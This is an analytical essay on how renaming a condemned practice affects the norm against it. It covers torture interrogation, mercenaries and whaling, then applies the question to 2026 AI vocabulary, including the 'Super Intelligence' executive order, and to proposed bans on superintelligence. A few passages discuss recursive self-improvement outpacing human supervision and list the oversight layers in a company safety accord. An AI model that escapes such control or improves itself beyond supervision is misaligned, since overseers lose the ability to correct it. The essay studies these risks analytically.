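Realists hold that states act on power and interest and obey norms when doing so requires little sacrifice. They conclude that if a powerful government can keep a forbidden practice by renaming it, the taboo never constrained that government. The CIA's interrogation programme fits this view well. The Justice Department replaced its definition of torture in 2004 but left the approved techniques in place. Schmidt and Sikkink (2019), in *Breaking the Ban*, add that cruel treatment continued in secret prisons until late 2007, and that the administration secured a law giving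 officials immunity for what they had already done.

Constructivists, who think shared ideas shape what states want and can justify, see the same behaviour as a concession. A government that calls torture something else, they argue, has accepted that torture is wrong, since otherwise it would not need the other name. Its words then limit what it can say next, and critics can hold it to them. In late 2005, after reports of secret prisons in Eastern Europe, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice travelled to Europe and promised that the ban on cruel treatment bound American personnel anywhere in the world. Her audience was suspicious, and she had to clarify that she meant all American interrogators. That December President Bush dropped his threat to veto Senator John McCain's ban on cruel treatment and agreed to it, saying he wanted the world to know that the government did not torture. This gave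 his critics a promise to use against him, but he loosened it when he signed the ban by adding that he would interpret the law with the aim of protecting Americans from attack.

Realists and constructivists both expect renaming, so it cannot settle the argument between them on its own. Realists expect the powerful state's wording to prevail, while constructivists think that depends on whether others accept it. Stimmer (2019), in *Norm Contestation in International Politics*, compares US attempts to reinterpret the ban on torture and the right of self-defence because of terrorism. In 1986 the United States bombed Libya after an attack on a Berlin discotheque and called the bombing self-defence. France and Spain closed their airspace to the bombers, and 79 states voted to condemn the raid at the UN. In 2001 the United States made a similar claim about Afghanistan, whose rulers were sheltering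 al-Qaeda. In this case NATO invoked its collective defence clause for the first time, and only a handful of states openly objected.

The same government failed to win acceptance for its reading of torture in the same decade, so power cannot be the whole explanation. But the comparison is imperfect, because the United States argued openly for a wider right of self-defence and gave a reason that other governments shared, whereas it tried to hide its treatment of prisoners. A realist could also reply that it went ahead with both the war and the interrogations.

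### When the justification changes the rule

Both accounts can treat the rule as fixed while states argue over it. Duroy (2026), in *When intelligence accountability backfires*, argues that repeated legal justification can change the rule itself, even if its wording stays the same. Until 2001, governments mostly refused to discuss what their intelligence services did. Leaks and lawsuits then forced democracies to explain themselves. They rarely changed their policies, but defended them with legal arguments, some of which succeeded.

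Duroy measures the effect on three dimensions of a legal rule. Obligation is the extent to which states are bound by it, precision is how clearly it separates what is allowed from what is forbidden, and delegation is the authority that courts and other third parties have to interpret it. Four mechanisms can weaken a rule's hold on states:

- **Silence reduces obligation.** In 2022 President Biden announced that an American strike had killed the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri in Kabul, without claiming that international law allowed it. The Taliban protested, but other governments praised the killing or said nothing. If this happens often enough, the rule starts to look optional.
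- **An unresolved dispute reduces precision.** The United States has long claimed that self-defence permits strikes on armed groups in countries it is not fighting. Some states agree with parts of this claim and others do not, so the limits have become harder to identify.
- **Acceptance makes the rule more precise but also more permissive.** In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that governments were collecting communications data in bulk. Over the next decade they argued that this was compatible with the right to privacy, and they mostly prevailed.
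- **Endorsement by a court reduces delegation.** In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held that bulk interception was not unlawful in principle. It set an eight-part test that examines a country's safeguards on paper and largely trusts the government's word that the interception is necessary.

The last three make evasion in Buzas's sense easier. A surveillance agency that follows the approved procedure can comply with the wording of privacy law while defeating its purpose.

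Secret legal opinions add to the problem because they build on one another inside a government for years without outside criticism. By the time they leak, the government has used them to justify so much of its conduct that it will not give them up. The lawyers who write them can also carry the arguments elsewhere. John Yoo, one of the two lawyers behind the 2002 torture memo, teaches law at Berkeley, and the other, Jay Bybee, is a federal appeals judge.

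Surveillance is Duroy's best example because a court visibly changed its position. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled against indiscriminate retention of communications data, then decided in 2020 that a state could order it when facing a serious threat to national security. In other cases, it is hard to know how much international law constrained intelligence services to begin with, because they paid little attention to it when they worked in complete secrecy. Duroy limits the findings to intelligence and accepts that the content of a rule usually survives when other states and courts decisively reject a justification.

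Stimmer treats the response to the September 11 attacks as a case of states agreeing on self-defence, while Duroy sees two decades of unresolved argument. Both can be right, because after such a large attack governments accepted a war against a regime that sheltered the attackers, but they never agreed on how much further the right to self-defence extended.

### Disputing a rule or disputing its reach

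Deitelhoff and Zimmermann distinguish disputes over a norm's validity (whether it should bind anyone) from disputes over its application (whether it covers a particular case). An officer who says that tear gas in a tunnel is not chemical warfare disputes the application of the ban, while one who says that armies should be free to use poison gas disputes its validity. Their working paper, *Things we lost in the fire* (2013), predicts that disputes over validity will often weaken a norm over time, whereas disputes over application leave the norm itself unquestioned.

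*International Norm Disputes* (2023) applies the distinction to four modern norms (the torture ban, the whaling moratorium, the responsibility to protect and the duty to prosecute international crimes) and to two older practices, privateering and the transatlantic slave trade. The book supports the prediction but adds that disputes over application are safe only if they do not become permanent. In the modern cases, challengers moved on to attacking a norm's validity when they thought international institutions were treating them unfairly. In the two historical cases, the deciding factor was the challengers' relative power.

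Renaming looks like a dispute over application, because the speaker accepts the ban but denies that it covers the act. The theory therefore predicts little harm to the ban unless the argument goes on indefinitely. Schmidt and Sikkink think this is too generous to the Bush administration, which they accuse of "covert validity contestation". American officials publicly disputed only whether their methods were torture, while their lawyers privately argued that the president could authorize torture if necessary. Schmidt and Sikkink see this as a challenge to the ban itself, because they regard its lack of exceptions as part of its core.

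That criticism is convincing for the argument about presidential power, which amounts to an exception. It is less convincing for the narrow definition of "severe pain", since a lawyer can define torture too narrowly and still believe that it is never permissible. A secret attack on a norm's validity also reaches a limited audience, although here that audience included foreign governments that were helping to run the programme.

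Stimmer divides disputes differently, separating the "frame" (the rule a state invokes as its justification) from the "claim" (the action it says the rule allows). This gives four possible endings:

| | States agree on the action | States disagree on the action |
|---|---|---|
| They agree on the rule | Clarification | Recognition |
| They disagree on the rule | Neglect | Impasse |

Neglect, in which others tolerate an act without accepting the label for it, suits a government that has renamed something. In 2002 Germany, the Netherlands and Britain rejected the American term "unlawful combatants" for the prisoners at Guantánamo Bay and wanted them treated as prisoners of war. But they broadly accepted American assurances that the treatment was lawful, so the United States could continue as before without winning the argument about the name.

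### The torture ban after 2001

In a 2014 article, Vincent Keating examined how other governments publicly responded to the American position on torture and found that they did not come to support it. Stimmer, who combines content analysis with interviews, classifies the dispute as a clarification because other governments eventually rejected the American interpretation of the ban and the United States itself abandoned it. On this account, the dispute made the ban clearer, since states had confirmed that it covered waterboarding.

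The rejection took years. At first American officials described their country as a nation of laws, and its good reputation led allied governments to mostly believe the denial. A senior British intelligence official later told a parliamentary committee that the possibility of torture had not come to mind because the Americans were Britain's closest ally. As more leaked, American officials talked less about their country's values and more about preventing attacks. The denial damaged the country's reputation, and the allies became openly critical.

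Public statements are weak evidence of what governments believe or do, so Schmidt and Sikkink looked at treaty records, leaked diplomatic cables, scores for human rights abuses, and enforcement.

The treaty records show little damage. No state withdrew from the Convention Against Torture, and membership rose from just over 120 in 2000 to 162 in 2017. However, ten of the 40 or so new members refused to recognize the authority of the committee that monitors the treaty, compared with five of the earlier members. Four newcomers also rejected the treaty's definition of torture where it conflicted with their own law, as the United States had done when it joined in 1994. This may reflect American influence, or reluctant countries may have joined last. Other members became less tolerant of such exceptions; few had objected to them before 2000, but 26 did afterwards.

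To study private reactions, Schmidt and Sikkink used 251,287 State Department cables published by WikiLeaks. The collection contains nothing classified top secret and covers some countries much better than others, but it records what officials said when they did not expect their words to become public. Several allies acted on their objections. Worries about what would happen to captured fighters held up a Dutch deployment to Afghanistan for nearly two and a half years. Britain began requiring the American embassy to submit a request for every intelligence flight through the country, to avoid becoming complicit in unlawful acts.

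Some governments borrowed the American vocabulary. An EU official complained in 2004 that Sudan had adopted the idea of "illegal combatants" to justify its own conduct. After an alleged coup attempt in the Comoros, the authorities said they had used "enhanced interrogation techniques" on detainees, whom they described as enemy combatants with fewer rights than citizens. This imitation is the clearest sign that the new terms did harm outside the United States. Other abusive governments used the American record to deflect criticism. In a 2007 UN debate, China, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Cuba argued that the United States had no standing to lecture them and accused it of hypocrisy, a charge that makes sense only if torture is wrong.

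The scores come from a dataset that rates 202 countries on torture from 0 to 2 each year between 1981 and 2011, on a scale Schmidt and Sikkink reversed so that higher means worse. The world average rose during the 1980s and was roughly flat after 2000, so American policy did not set off a global increase. But 40 countries took an active part in the CIA's programme by helping with kidnappings, hosting secret prisons or torturing prisoners on its behalf. Their average scores did not differ significantly from those of other countries before 2001 but were worse afterwards, although the democracies among them did not deteriorate.

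Schmidt and Sikkink suggest that these governments took working with the CIA as permission to torture. They considered whether publicity had led monitors to look harder at the CIA's partners, but the European partners got most of the publicity, and the jump in 2006–2007 came almost entirely from countries outside Europe, such as Algeria, Yemen and Jordan. It is harder to rule out that some of these governments faced growing threats of their own and would have tortured more people anyway. It is also impossible to tell from the numbers how much of the effect came from the American vocabulary and how much from working alongside the CIA.

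Enforcement became stronger, at least in Europe. In 2009 an Italian court convicted 23 Americans in their absence for seizing a man in Milan and sending him to Egypt, where he was tortured. The judge ruled that what the US government called "extraordinary rendition" was kidnapping under Italian law. The European Court of Human Rights found that a CIA team's treatment of a prisoner at Skopje airport amounted to torture. It also ordered Poland to compensate Abu Zubaydah and another man, both of whom the CIA had held in Poland. The number of countries with an open invitation to UN human rights investigators rose from 32 in 2001 to 94 in 2011.

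Schmidt and Sikkink call the overall effect heterogeneous, which is less reassuring than Stimmer's result. The results differ partly because of method, since a ban can become clearer in governments' statements even as some governments break it more often. Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff (2024), in *Contestation from Within*, also find that the American challenge did not spread to the wider human rights system. African governments' objections to the duty to prosecute did spread, growing into broader challenges to international criminal justice.

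The norm against torture may have weakened most inside the United States. Schmidt and Sikkink point to more favourable portrayals of torture in popular culture and to Donald Trump's campaign promise of methods "a hell of a lot worse than waterboarding". The Obama administration stopped the practice but held no one accountable, and in 2018 Gina Haspel, who had been deeply involved in the programme, became director of the CIA. García Iommi (2019) argues in *Norm internalisation revisited* that even a norm everyone formally accepts can still be disputed and can regress.

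### Five cases compared

If renaming weakens a taboo, other actors should copy it, the altered definition should last, and protests should fade. If it confirms the taboo, the renamer should eventually have to drop the new label, drafters should tighten the text, and the renamer's reputation should suffer. None of these signs is conclusive. For example, drafters may tighten a text because they are committed to the norm, but they would not need to if the old text had worked.

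| Case | Signs of weakening | Signs of confirmation | On balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tear gas | The US still excludes it from "chemical weapons"; Russia is accused of using it much as US troops did in Vietnam | The 1993 treaty explicitly bans it as a method of warfare; 34 countries protested in 2026 | Confirmed for war; the label is still disputed |
| White phosphorus | Israel and the US-led coalition used it in cities; the definition is unchanged | The US had to retract its account of Fallujah; more states support a review | Little change |
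| Interrogation | Sudan and the Comoros borrowed US terms; abuse rose among undemocratic partners | The US withdrew the memos and ended the programme; courts found torture | Confirmed in law, weaker in some states |
| Mercenaries | The UN adopted the industry's name; governments ignored later combat contracts | The first combat companies closed | Weakened |
| Whaling | Japan resumed commercial whaling in its own waters | A court rejected the research claim; the Antarctic hunt ended | Confirmed, but Japan left |

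Tear gas supports the constructivists more than it may seem to, because Russia denies using it in Ukraine rather than claiming a right to use it. White phosphorus offers little evidence for either side. The treaty's definition already excluded smoke shells, so governments did not need to move them out of a condemned category, and the outcry over Fallujah was as much about a false account of the battle as about a broken norm.

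How much renaming mercenary companies weakened the norm against them depends on how strong the norm was to begin with. If policymakers had always been largely indifferent, as some historians argue, the new name worked because the norm was already weak, and it did little to weaken it further. But the UN did stop calling these companies mercenaries.

Whaling shows what can happen after a label fails. *Changing Norms to Protect Whales* (2013) notes that Norway, Russia, Japan and Iceland had either opted out of the international rules or exploited loopholes in them. Japan also challenged the norm more directly. Imawan and Surwandono (2025), in *The Failure of Japanese Whale Diplomacy*, describe its attempt to persuade the world that whaling was part of preserving a culture, which would have justified hunting without any claim to be doing science. When neither the scientific nor the cultural argument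 worked, Japan left the International Whaling Commission and whaled openly. The remaining members kept their moratorium, and the norm became clearer but no longer covered a major whaling nation.

### When renaming did most damage

Renaming did the most harm where officials did not expect to be punished. Schmidt and Sikkink found that whether officials expected punishment mattered more than whether a country had written the torture ban into law. In 2004 an Irish official warned the Americans that if a plane carrying prisoners stopped at Shannon airport, government lawyers might have to conclude that Ireland had violated the torture conventions. This gave Irish officials a reason to question American assurances, however the Americans described the flights. Officials in undemocratic partner countries had little to fear from their own courts, and those countries' human rights records got worse.

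Silence from other governments also made a difference. Few of them said anything when Nigeria's president called hired fighters "technicians", and the description did him little harm. The main torture memo leaked within two years and was withdrawn after criticism. The US government left the CIA's drone strikes unacknowledged for much longer, and its legal position had become fixed by the time President Obama publicly defended their legality in 2013. The rules on self-defence were also less settled than the torture ban, so the delay was probably not the only reason the dispute over drone strikes has lasted.

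A new name is especially hard to reverse once other people have written rules that use it. Governments, companies and the UN wrote codes and a draft treaty for "private military and security companies", and all of them would need rewriting if the old word returned. European surveillance agencies have a similar advantage now that courts have approved a procedure for bulk interception. Only the memos and the programme sustained "enhanced interrogation", and a new president could cancel both.

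The design of the original ban matters too. *Legal Deterrence by Denial* examines "gray zone" aggression, such as spreading disinformation or using fishing boats to harass a neighbour's ships. Aggressors keep these activities below the level of armed force because international law reserves its clearest prohibitions for war. Interrogators had a similar incentive to stay below the line for torture. The article proposes giving gray zone aggression its own legal definition and criminalising its methods, so that staying below the line for war would no longer be enough to avoid a clear prohibition. That would leave less room for evasion, but the new offence would also need a threshold, and some states would try to stay just below it.

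## Which contested AI capabilities have already been renamed?

AI developers began changing their vocabulary, often for commercial reasons, before any government had banned what they were building, whereas private military companies took a new name after states had condemned the old one. In September 2026, the US government ordered its agencies to call all artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", a term campaigners had been trying to stigmatize. The order applied the term even to ordinary software such as spam filters.

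### What companies call their goal

For years the AI industry called its goal artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejected the term as imprecise and burdened with "sci-fi baggage and hype". He preferred "powerful AI", which he described as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies.

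What Amodei calls "powerful AI" is close to what other people call superintelligence, and his phrase is a milder name for a contested capability. But his essay defines the phrase, so it can mislead only people who hear it without the definition.

Meta chose a stronger word, "superintelligence". In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg told The Information, a technology news site, that superintelligence was "now in sight" because models were showing "early glimpses of self-improvement". His new research group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, aimed to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone. He said other laboratories wanted to automate all economically productive work, whereas Meta's users would often want help with simpler things in their own lives. The technology commentator Siegler, in *The Endless Rebranding of AI*, calls "personal superintelligence" marketing. Meta's Llama models had stumbled,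 and having its own term helped the company avoid looking like a latecomer to a field that other companies led.

Within days Mustafa Suleyman, who ran Microsoft's consumer AI work, was talking about "humanist superintelligence". He meant AI that helps with energy, education, medical care and food, as opposed to AGI or superintelligence "for its own sake". Both adjectives describe who would benefit from the technology without limiting how capable it would be.

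Siegler suspected that Microsoft also chose the name because its contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI, and working on something with another name might give it a way back to the most advanced research. If so, this was definitional evasion of a contract rather than a taboo. In October 2025 the two companies rewrote the contract to let Microsoft pursue AGI, but the next month Suleyman still announced a superintelligence team and published an essay on humanist superintelligence. Microsoft kept the name when it no longer needed a way around the contract, so it probably also liked how the name sounded.

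### The AGI clause

The journalist Steven Levy, whom Siegler quotes, described how the contract worked in mid-2025. OpenAI could deny its new technology to Microsoft if OpenAI's board made two findings. The first was that its models had achieved AGI, which OpenAI's charter defines as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The second was that this was "sufficient AGI", meaning that the model could generate enough profit, upwards of $100 billion, to reward Microsoft and the other investors. Microsoft could challenge the first finding only by suing. The second required Microsoft's agreement, which it could not unreasonably refuse.

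A government accused of torture wants a narrow definition of torture, but OpenAI had a reason to want a wide definition of AGI, because declaring that it had achieved AGI would release it from an obligation. Microsoft had a reason to want a narrow one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, kept hinting that AGI was near, while Microsoft's Satya Nadella dismissed such talk as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Both may have been sincere, but each held the view that suited his company. Altman told Levy in 2023 that the vague standard gave OpenAI's board "a lot of control".

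The whaling convention had a similar weakness, since it let Japan judge whether its own hunt was research. OpenAI and Microsoft fixed the weakness in their agreement much faster. Their October 2025 agreement required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 even if the panel confirmed that AGI had arrived. In April 2026 the companies changed the terms again, so that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depended on OpenAI's technical progress.

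By September 2026 OpenAI was talking about an "AGI era". Two years earlier, using that phrase could have started a legal dispute with OpenAI's largest investor. A change in their contract made the phrase less risky to use, though better models had also given OpenAI more reason to use it.

### Is "research acceleration" recursive self-improvement?

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and build better AI systems, which then do the same. Many people who want to prohibit superintelligence fear this process most, because it could move faster than anyone can supervise. OpenAI uses calmer words for its own work in this area. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it said it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

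An intern works on tasks that other people choose and check. If OpenAI's system fits that description, it automates only part of the process of developing AI. AI is helping to make AI, and each better model can presumably help more, but people still decide what to try and whether to train a successor. "Research acceleration" is a fair name for this, and "recursive self-improvement" would overstate it.

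The name will become harder to defend if OpenAI reaches its next goal. An automated researcher that chose its own experiments and trained its own successor would fit the ordinary meaning of recursive self-improvement, though no single result would mark the change from acceleration to self-improvement. OpenAI may also keep using the word "intern" after it stops being accurate. However, the company has announced its target and deadline, which is evidence that it is not trying to conceal the programme.

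Meta has been blunter. In 2025, Zuckerberg presented signs of self-improvement as good news. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, more recently wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". Wang used the alarming term openly, but "fully unconstrained" leaves room for a constrained version that Meta could support.

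### How AI became "Super Intelligence"

President Trump has objected to the word "artificial" since at least July 2025, when he said at the launch of his AI plan that the technology was not artificial but "pure genius". Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, traces what followed. In December 2025, Trump suggested "supreme intelligence". On 19 September 2026, he opened an online poll offering "superior", "extreme" and "supreme" intelligence. Three days later, he told the UN General Assembly that all US documents would use "Super Intelligence", or SI, and that he hoped the rest of the world would do the same. A State Department official then told American diplomats to use the new term throughout their documents and negotiating positions.

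The executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, issued on 29 September, directs the executive branch to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" as far as the law permits, and to "not acknowledge" the old term. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, notes that the order exempts old rules, contracts and grants. The order gives the new term the legal definition that AI already had. It also gives the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and consider whether it should replace the one in the statute.

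On the same day the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to four layers of control for their most advanced models, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended
- a separate internal team that checks those controls
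- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board

The accord creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". These companies compete to build systems that many campaigners want to ban, and their leaders had now signed a document with the campaigners' word in its title. Because it was a safety document, signing it did not necessarily mean they accepted the president's vocabulary.

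### Stated reasons and likely ones

Trump told the UN that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". The order says the new term "more appropriately captures the promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of AI. Both reasons are about how impressive the name sounds.

Observers have suggested other reasons for the new name. Lawler (2026), in *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, treats it as part of an effort to shift the narrative about AI. Walker (2026), in *Trump orders AI rebrand as "super intelligence"*, places the speech amid protests over data centres, fears about jobs and public warnings from researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI. On this account, "Super Intelligence" is a euphemism for AI. Hendrix instead connects the term with Trump's wish to appear dominant. Siegler (2026), in *SIgh*, calls it a loyalty test for executives who cannot risk offending the president.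 That better explains why companies adopted the term than why Trump chose it.

None of this shows that Trump wanted to weaken a campaign against superintelligence. He was complaining about "artificial" three months before the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, and his September poll included names unrelated to the campaign. The timing does look suspicious at first, because a bill to ban superintelligence appeared the day after the UN speech and its sponsors had announced it earlier that month. But Walker found it unclear whether Trump even meant to invoke the existing meaning of "superintelligence". Trump most likely wanted a grander name and chose one that already had a meaning.

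### How far the term has spread

Some of Trump's allies quickly adopted "superintelligence", or "SI", in place of "AI". On 8 October Trump wrote that the White House considered anyone who said "artificial intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". Hours later Marc Benioff announced that his software company, Salesforce, would rename its AIForce product SIForce, according to InternetUA's *Керівники технокомпаній підтримали пропозицію Трампа називати ШІ «суперінтелектом»* (2026). Elon Musk had already promised to rename SpaceXAI as SpaceXSI. Two days after Trump's post, Microsoft's Satya Nadella called for an "emergency brake" on the technology and repeatedly referred to it as superintelligence. A Korean news report by 문 (2026), *"AI 대신 SI"…트럼프 압박에 용어 바꾸는 美 빅테크*, describes more mixed usage in the companies' financial reporting. SpaceX switched to "SI" in its third-quarter report. Microsoft used "SI"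 eight times in a letter to shareholders but kept "AI" in its results, while Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, continued to use "AI".

The government has been inconsistent too. Scribner (2026) reported in *Trump* that the White House itself was still using "AI" on the day of the "enemy" post. Giella found that officials were mostly complying in December, but that several agencies' websites used both terms. A State Department page called one initiative the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but used "AI" four times further down. The Energy Department announced awards for Super Intelligence in science, but half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep the old term.

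In late November, after hearing the Fox News presenter Shannon Bream say "artificial intelligence", Trump wrote that Paul Atkins, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would "soon be making that term mandatory", referring to "Super Intelligence". Inquisitr's *Trump says SEC's Paul Atkins will make 'Super Intelligence' mandatory* (2026) points out that the commission regulates stock and bond markets and has little or no power over broadcasters. It decides what listed companies must disclose, so it might try to set the wording of their filings, but Trump did not describe any such rule. Tangermann (2026), in *Trump Furious That Nobody Is Calling AI by His Dingbat New Name*, concludes that the term has "simply not caught on at all". The article is openly hostile to Trump, and several large companies do use the term. But Trump was still correcting a presenter on a friendly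 network two months after his order, so he has clearly not changed how most people talk.

### Why this is label dilution

Superintelligence normally means AI that surpasses people at nearly everything. The order uses the word for anything federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That includes any machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" to meet goals people have set, such as a spam filter predicting which messages are junk.

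| Whose usage | Spam filter | Today's leading chatbots | AI that outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most researchers and campaigners | No | No | Yes |
| The models covered by the White House accord | No | Yes | Yes |
| The executive order | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A politician who calls for a ban on superintelligence is now using the government's name for everything in the bottom row, although banning all of it would be absurd and nobody wants to. The White House has launched a Super Intelligence competition for children. A voter who has heard about the competition might reasonably think a ban on "super intelligence" threatens homework helpers and search engines, and an opponent of the ban could encourage this belief while using the official vocabulary correctly. Representative Greg Casar, a sponsor of a bill to ban superintelligence, has already had to explain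 that it would not pause all AI systems, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Dilution also gives developers an answer to critics. A company accused of building superintelligence can reply that it has been selling Super Intelligence for years, like everyone else in the industry. The term then carries no stigma because it applies to every company.

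The legal effect is smaller. An executive order cannot change what a statute means, and a ban that defines the term itself would cover the same systems whatever the president calls them. The risk is greater for texts that use the word without defining it, such as resolutions, party platforms and joint statements between governments. If American diplomats follow their instructions, a US position on "Super Intelligence" will be a position on AI in general, and they will need another phrase for AI that might escape human control. Congress could also adopt a broad definition from Kratsios. A later law that used the term carelessly might then prohibit far too much, or a court might narrow that law in ways its drafters did not intend.

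"Super Intelligence" and "superintelligence" sound the same, so only readers can, in principle, tell them apart, by the space and the capitals. Journalists already use one spelling for both. Roll Call reported Trump's announcement with the older spelling, in the same article as the bill to ban superintelligence, and Giella's headline also uses the older spelling.

Few people have adopted the new term, which limits the damage for now, because a word loses its meaning only if people use it loosely. Some politicians are also defending the narrower sense. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, promised that from 2027 Congress would use "SI" only for large language models at or near superintelligence. The renaming could even backfire on the industry, since people who already fear superintelligence may become more suspicious of a chatbot when the government calls it a superintelligence.

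### Surveillance and weapons in Pentagon contracts

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over two AI capabilities that already carried a stigma. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon but refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, though it said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human involvement. In late February Anthropic would not drop its two exclusions, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately.

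The dispute was over what the words covered, and nobody in it defended the condemned activities. Amodei pointed out that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Anthropic counted this as mass surveillance. An official who counted only illegal surveillance as surveillance could allow it and still sincerely deny that the Pentagon was spying on Americans.

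OpenAI's contract, parts of which the company published, permitted "all lawful purposes". Its first version ruled out "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. After criticism, the parties added that nobody would "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with data bought from companies. This addressed Amodei's example but leaves room to argue about what is intentional.

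The contract barred the system from independently directing weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. That policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Pentagon can rewrite it. Such wording has a reasonable case behind it, since a supplier has no obvious authority to forbid what elected governments have made legal. But it lets the Pentagon partly determine the scope of a restriction on its own conduct, much as OpenAI's board could once decide what counted as AGI.

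### Developers have mostly advertised superintelligence

Most developers use the word "superintelligence" openly, so they don't seem to be ashamed of it yet. Meta named a laboratory after it, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left to start a company called Safe Superintelligence. Altman began using the word more often around the time that "AGI" became awkward in his dealings with Microsoft, which suggests that he found "superintelligence" less troublesome.

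O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that a company can justify a huge valuation before it has steady profits by claiming to be building humanity's last invention. If it also warns that the invention could be catastrophic, it appears to be the responsible guardian whom governments must consult, and public attention moves away from present harms such as the surveillance of warehouse workers. This explains why executives would exaggerate, but it treats nearly every warning as a sales pitch. A company that is selling shares also has a legal reason to disclose risks, whether or not they impress investors. Basu reports, for example, that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

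The advertising is evidence against any claim that euphemism has already taken over, but it is weak evidence about what would happen under a taboo. The CIA's lawyers and the mercenary companies risked prosecution or lost business if the old word stuck. No AI company has yet suffered comparable harm for saying "superintelligence", and several have used the word to raise money. They would probably drop it only when they began to lose investors, staff or permission to operate because of it.

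The adjectives "personal", "humanist" and "safe" all imply that the dangerous kind of superintelligence is somebody else's. Under pressure, a developer might first try relying on such an adjective instead of inventing a new word. It could accept a ban on superintelligence in general and argue that its own version belongs in a different category, much as armed companies accepted the ban on mercenaries.

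Past boasts would make a full denial harder. If Meta claimed after a ban that it had never worked on superintelligence, critics could cite the name of its laboratory and Zuckerberg's statement that the goal was in sight. Few actors in the earlier cases left such evidence of what they thought they were doing. But the government's renaming of AI weakens this evidence, because a company can say that in 2026 "super intelligence" was just the official term for AI.

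## Can a legal definition of superintelligence withstand renaming?

A court applying a ban on superintelligence can ignore what a developer calls its system, because statutes usually define their own terms and a judge compares the system with the definition. A judge can now learn very little from the name alone. NIST, the US standards agency, has had a web page about its AI work since 2017. The page is now titled *Super intelligence*, although it covers the agency's ordinary work on testing, guidelines and standards. NIST modified it on 30 September 2026, the day after the president ordered the change of vocabulary.

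A ban can still fail if nobody can apply its test. Some proposed bans describe the result their supporters fear, others measure what a system can do, and others forbid particular kinds of research. To compare them, suppose a company sells a "research accelerator" that chooses experiments, writes the code, runs the tests and interprets the results, doing most of the work of developing better AI. Employees set its goals and decide when to train a new model. The company calls it a tool for scientists and never mentions superintelligence.

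### Banning an outcome

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, organized the Statement on Superintelligence. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists signatories as different as the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon. They called for a ban on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control.

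Both halves of that sentence depend on things nobody can check in advance. An inspector cannot observe that a system is vastly more capable than people until somebody has built it, and by then the ban has failed. A company could train a series of models, each a little closer to the line, and say each time that the new one was not superintelligence, which would be true of all but the last. The research accelerator would be legal under this test, even if its customers used it to design the forbidden system. A prosecutor could argue that the accelerator was part of "developing" superintelligence, but would then have to show what the company intended.

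Other laws still work despite a good deal of this behaviour. Tax avoidance reduces a government's revenue, but the government can run on what it does collect. Many people who want to ban superintelligence believe that a single superintelligent system could be catastrophic, so a ban that most companies obeyed would not satisfy them.

Nuclear inspectors have an easier job because they can measure a bomb's ingredients without knowing what the owner intends. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. AI has no agreed equivalent, though some drafters use limits on computing power.

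The signatories can fairly answer that they were writing an appeal, not a statute. Campaigners for the 1994 American ban on "assault weapons" also used a loose phrase, and Congress turned it into a list of named models and physical features. But a list helps only if it names what makes the product dangerous. After the ban, manufacturers removed features such as bayonet mounts and flash suppressors and kept selling much the same rifles.

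### "Match or exceed"

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493, is the most detailed American attempt to define superintelligence by what a system can do. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, give two definitions, and a system that meets either one is forbidden:

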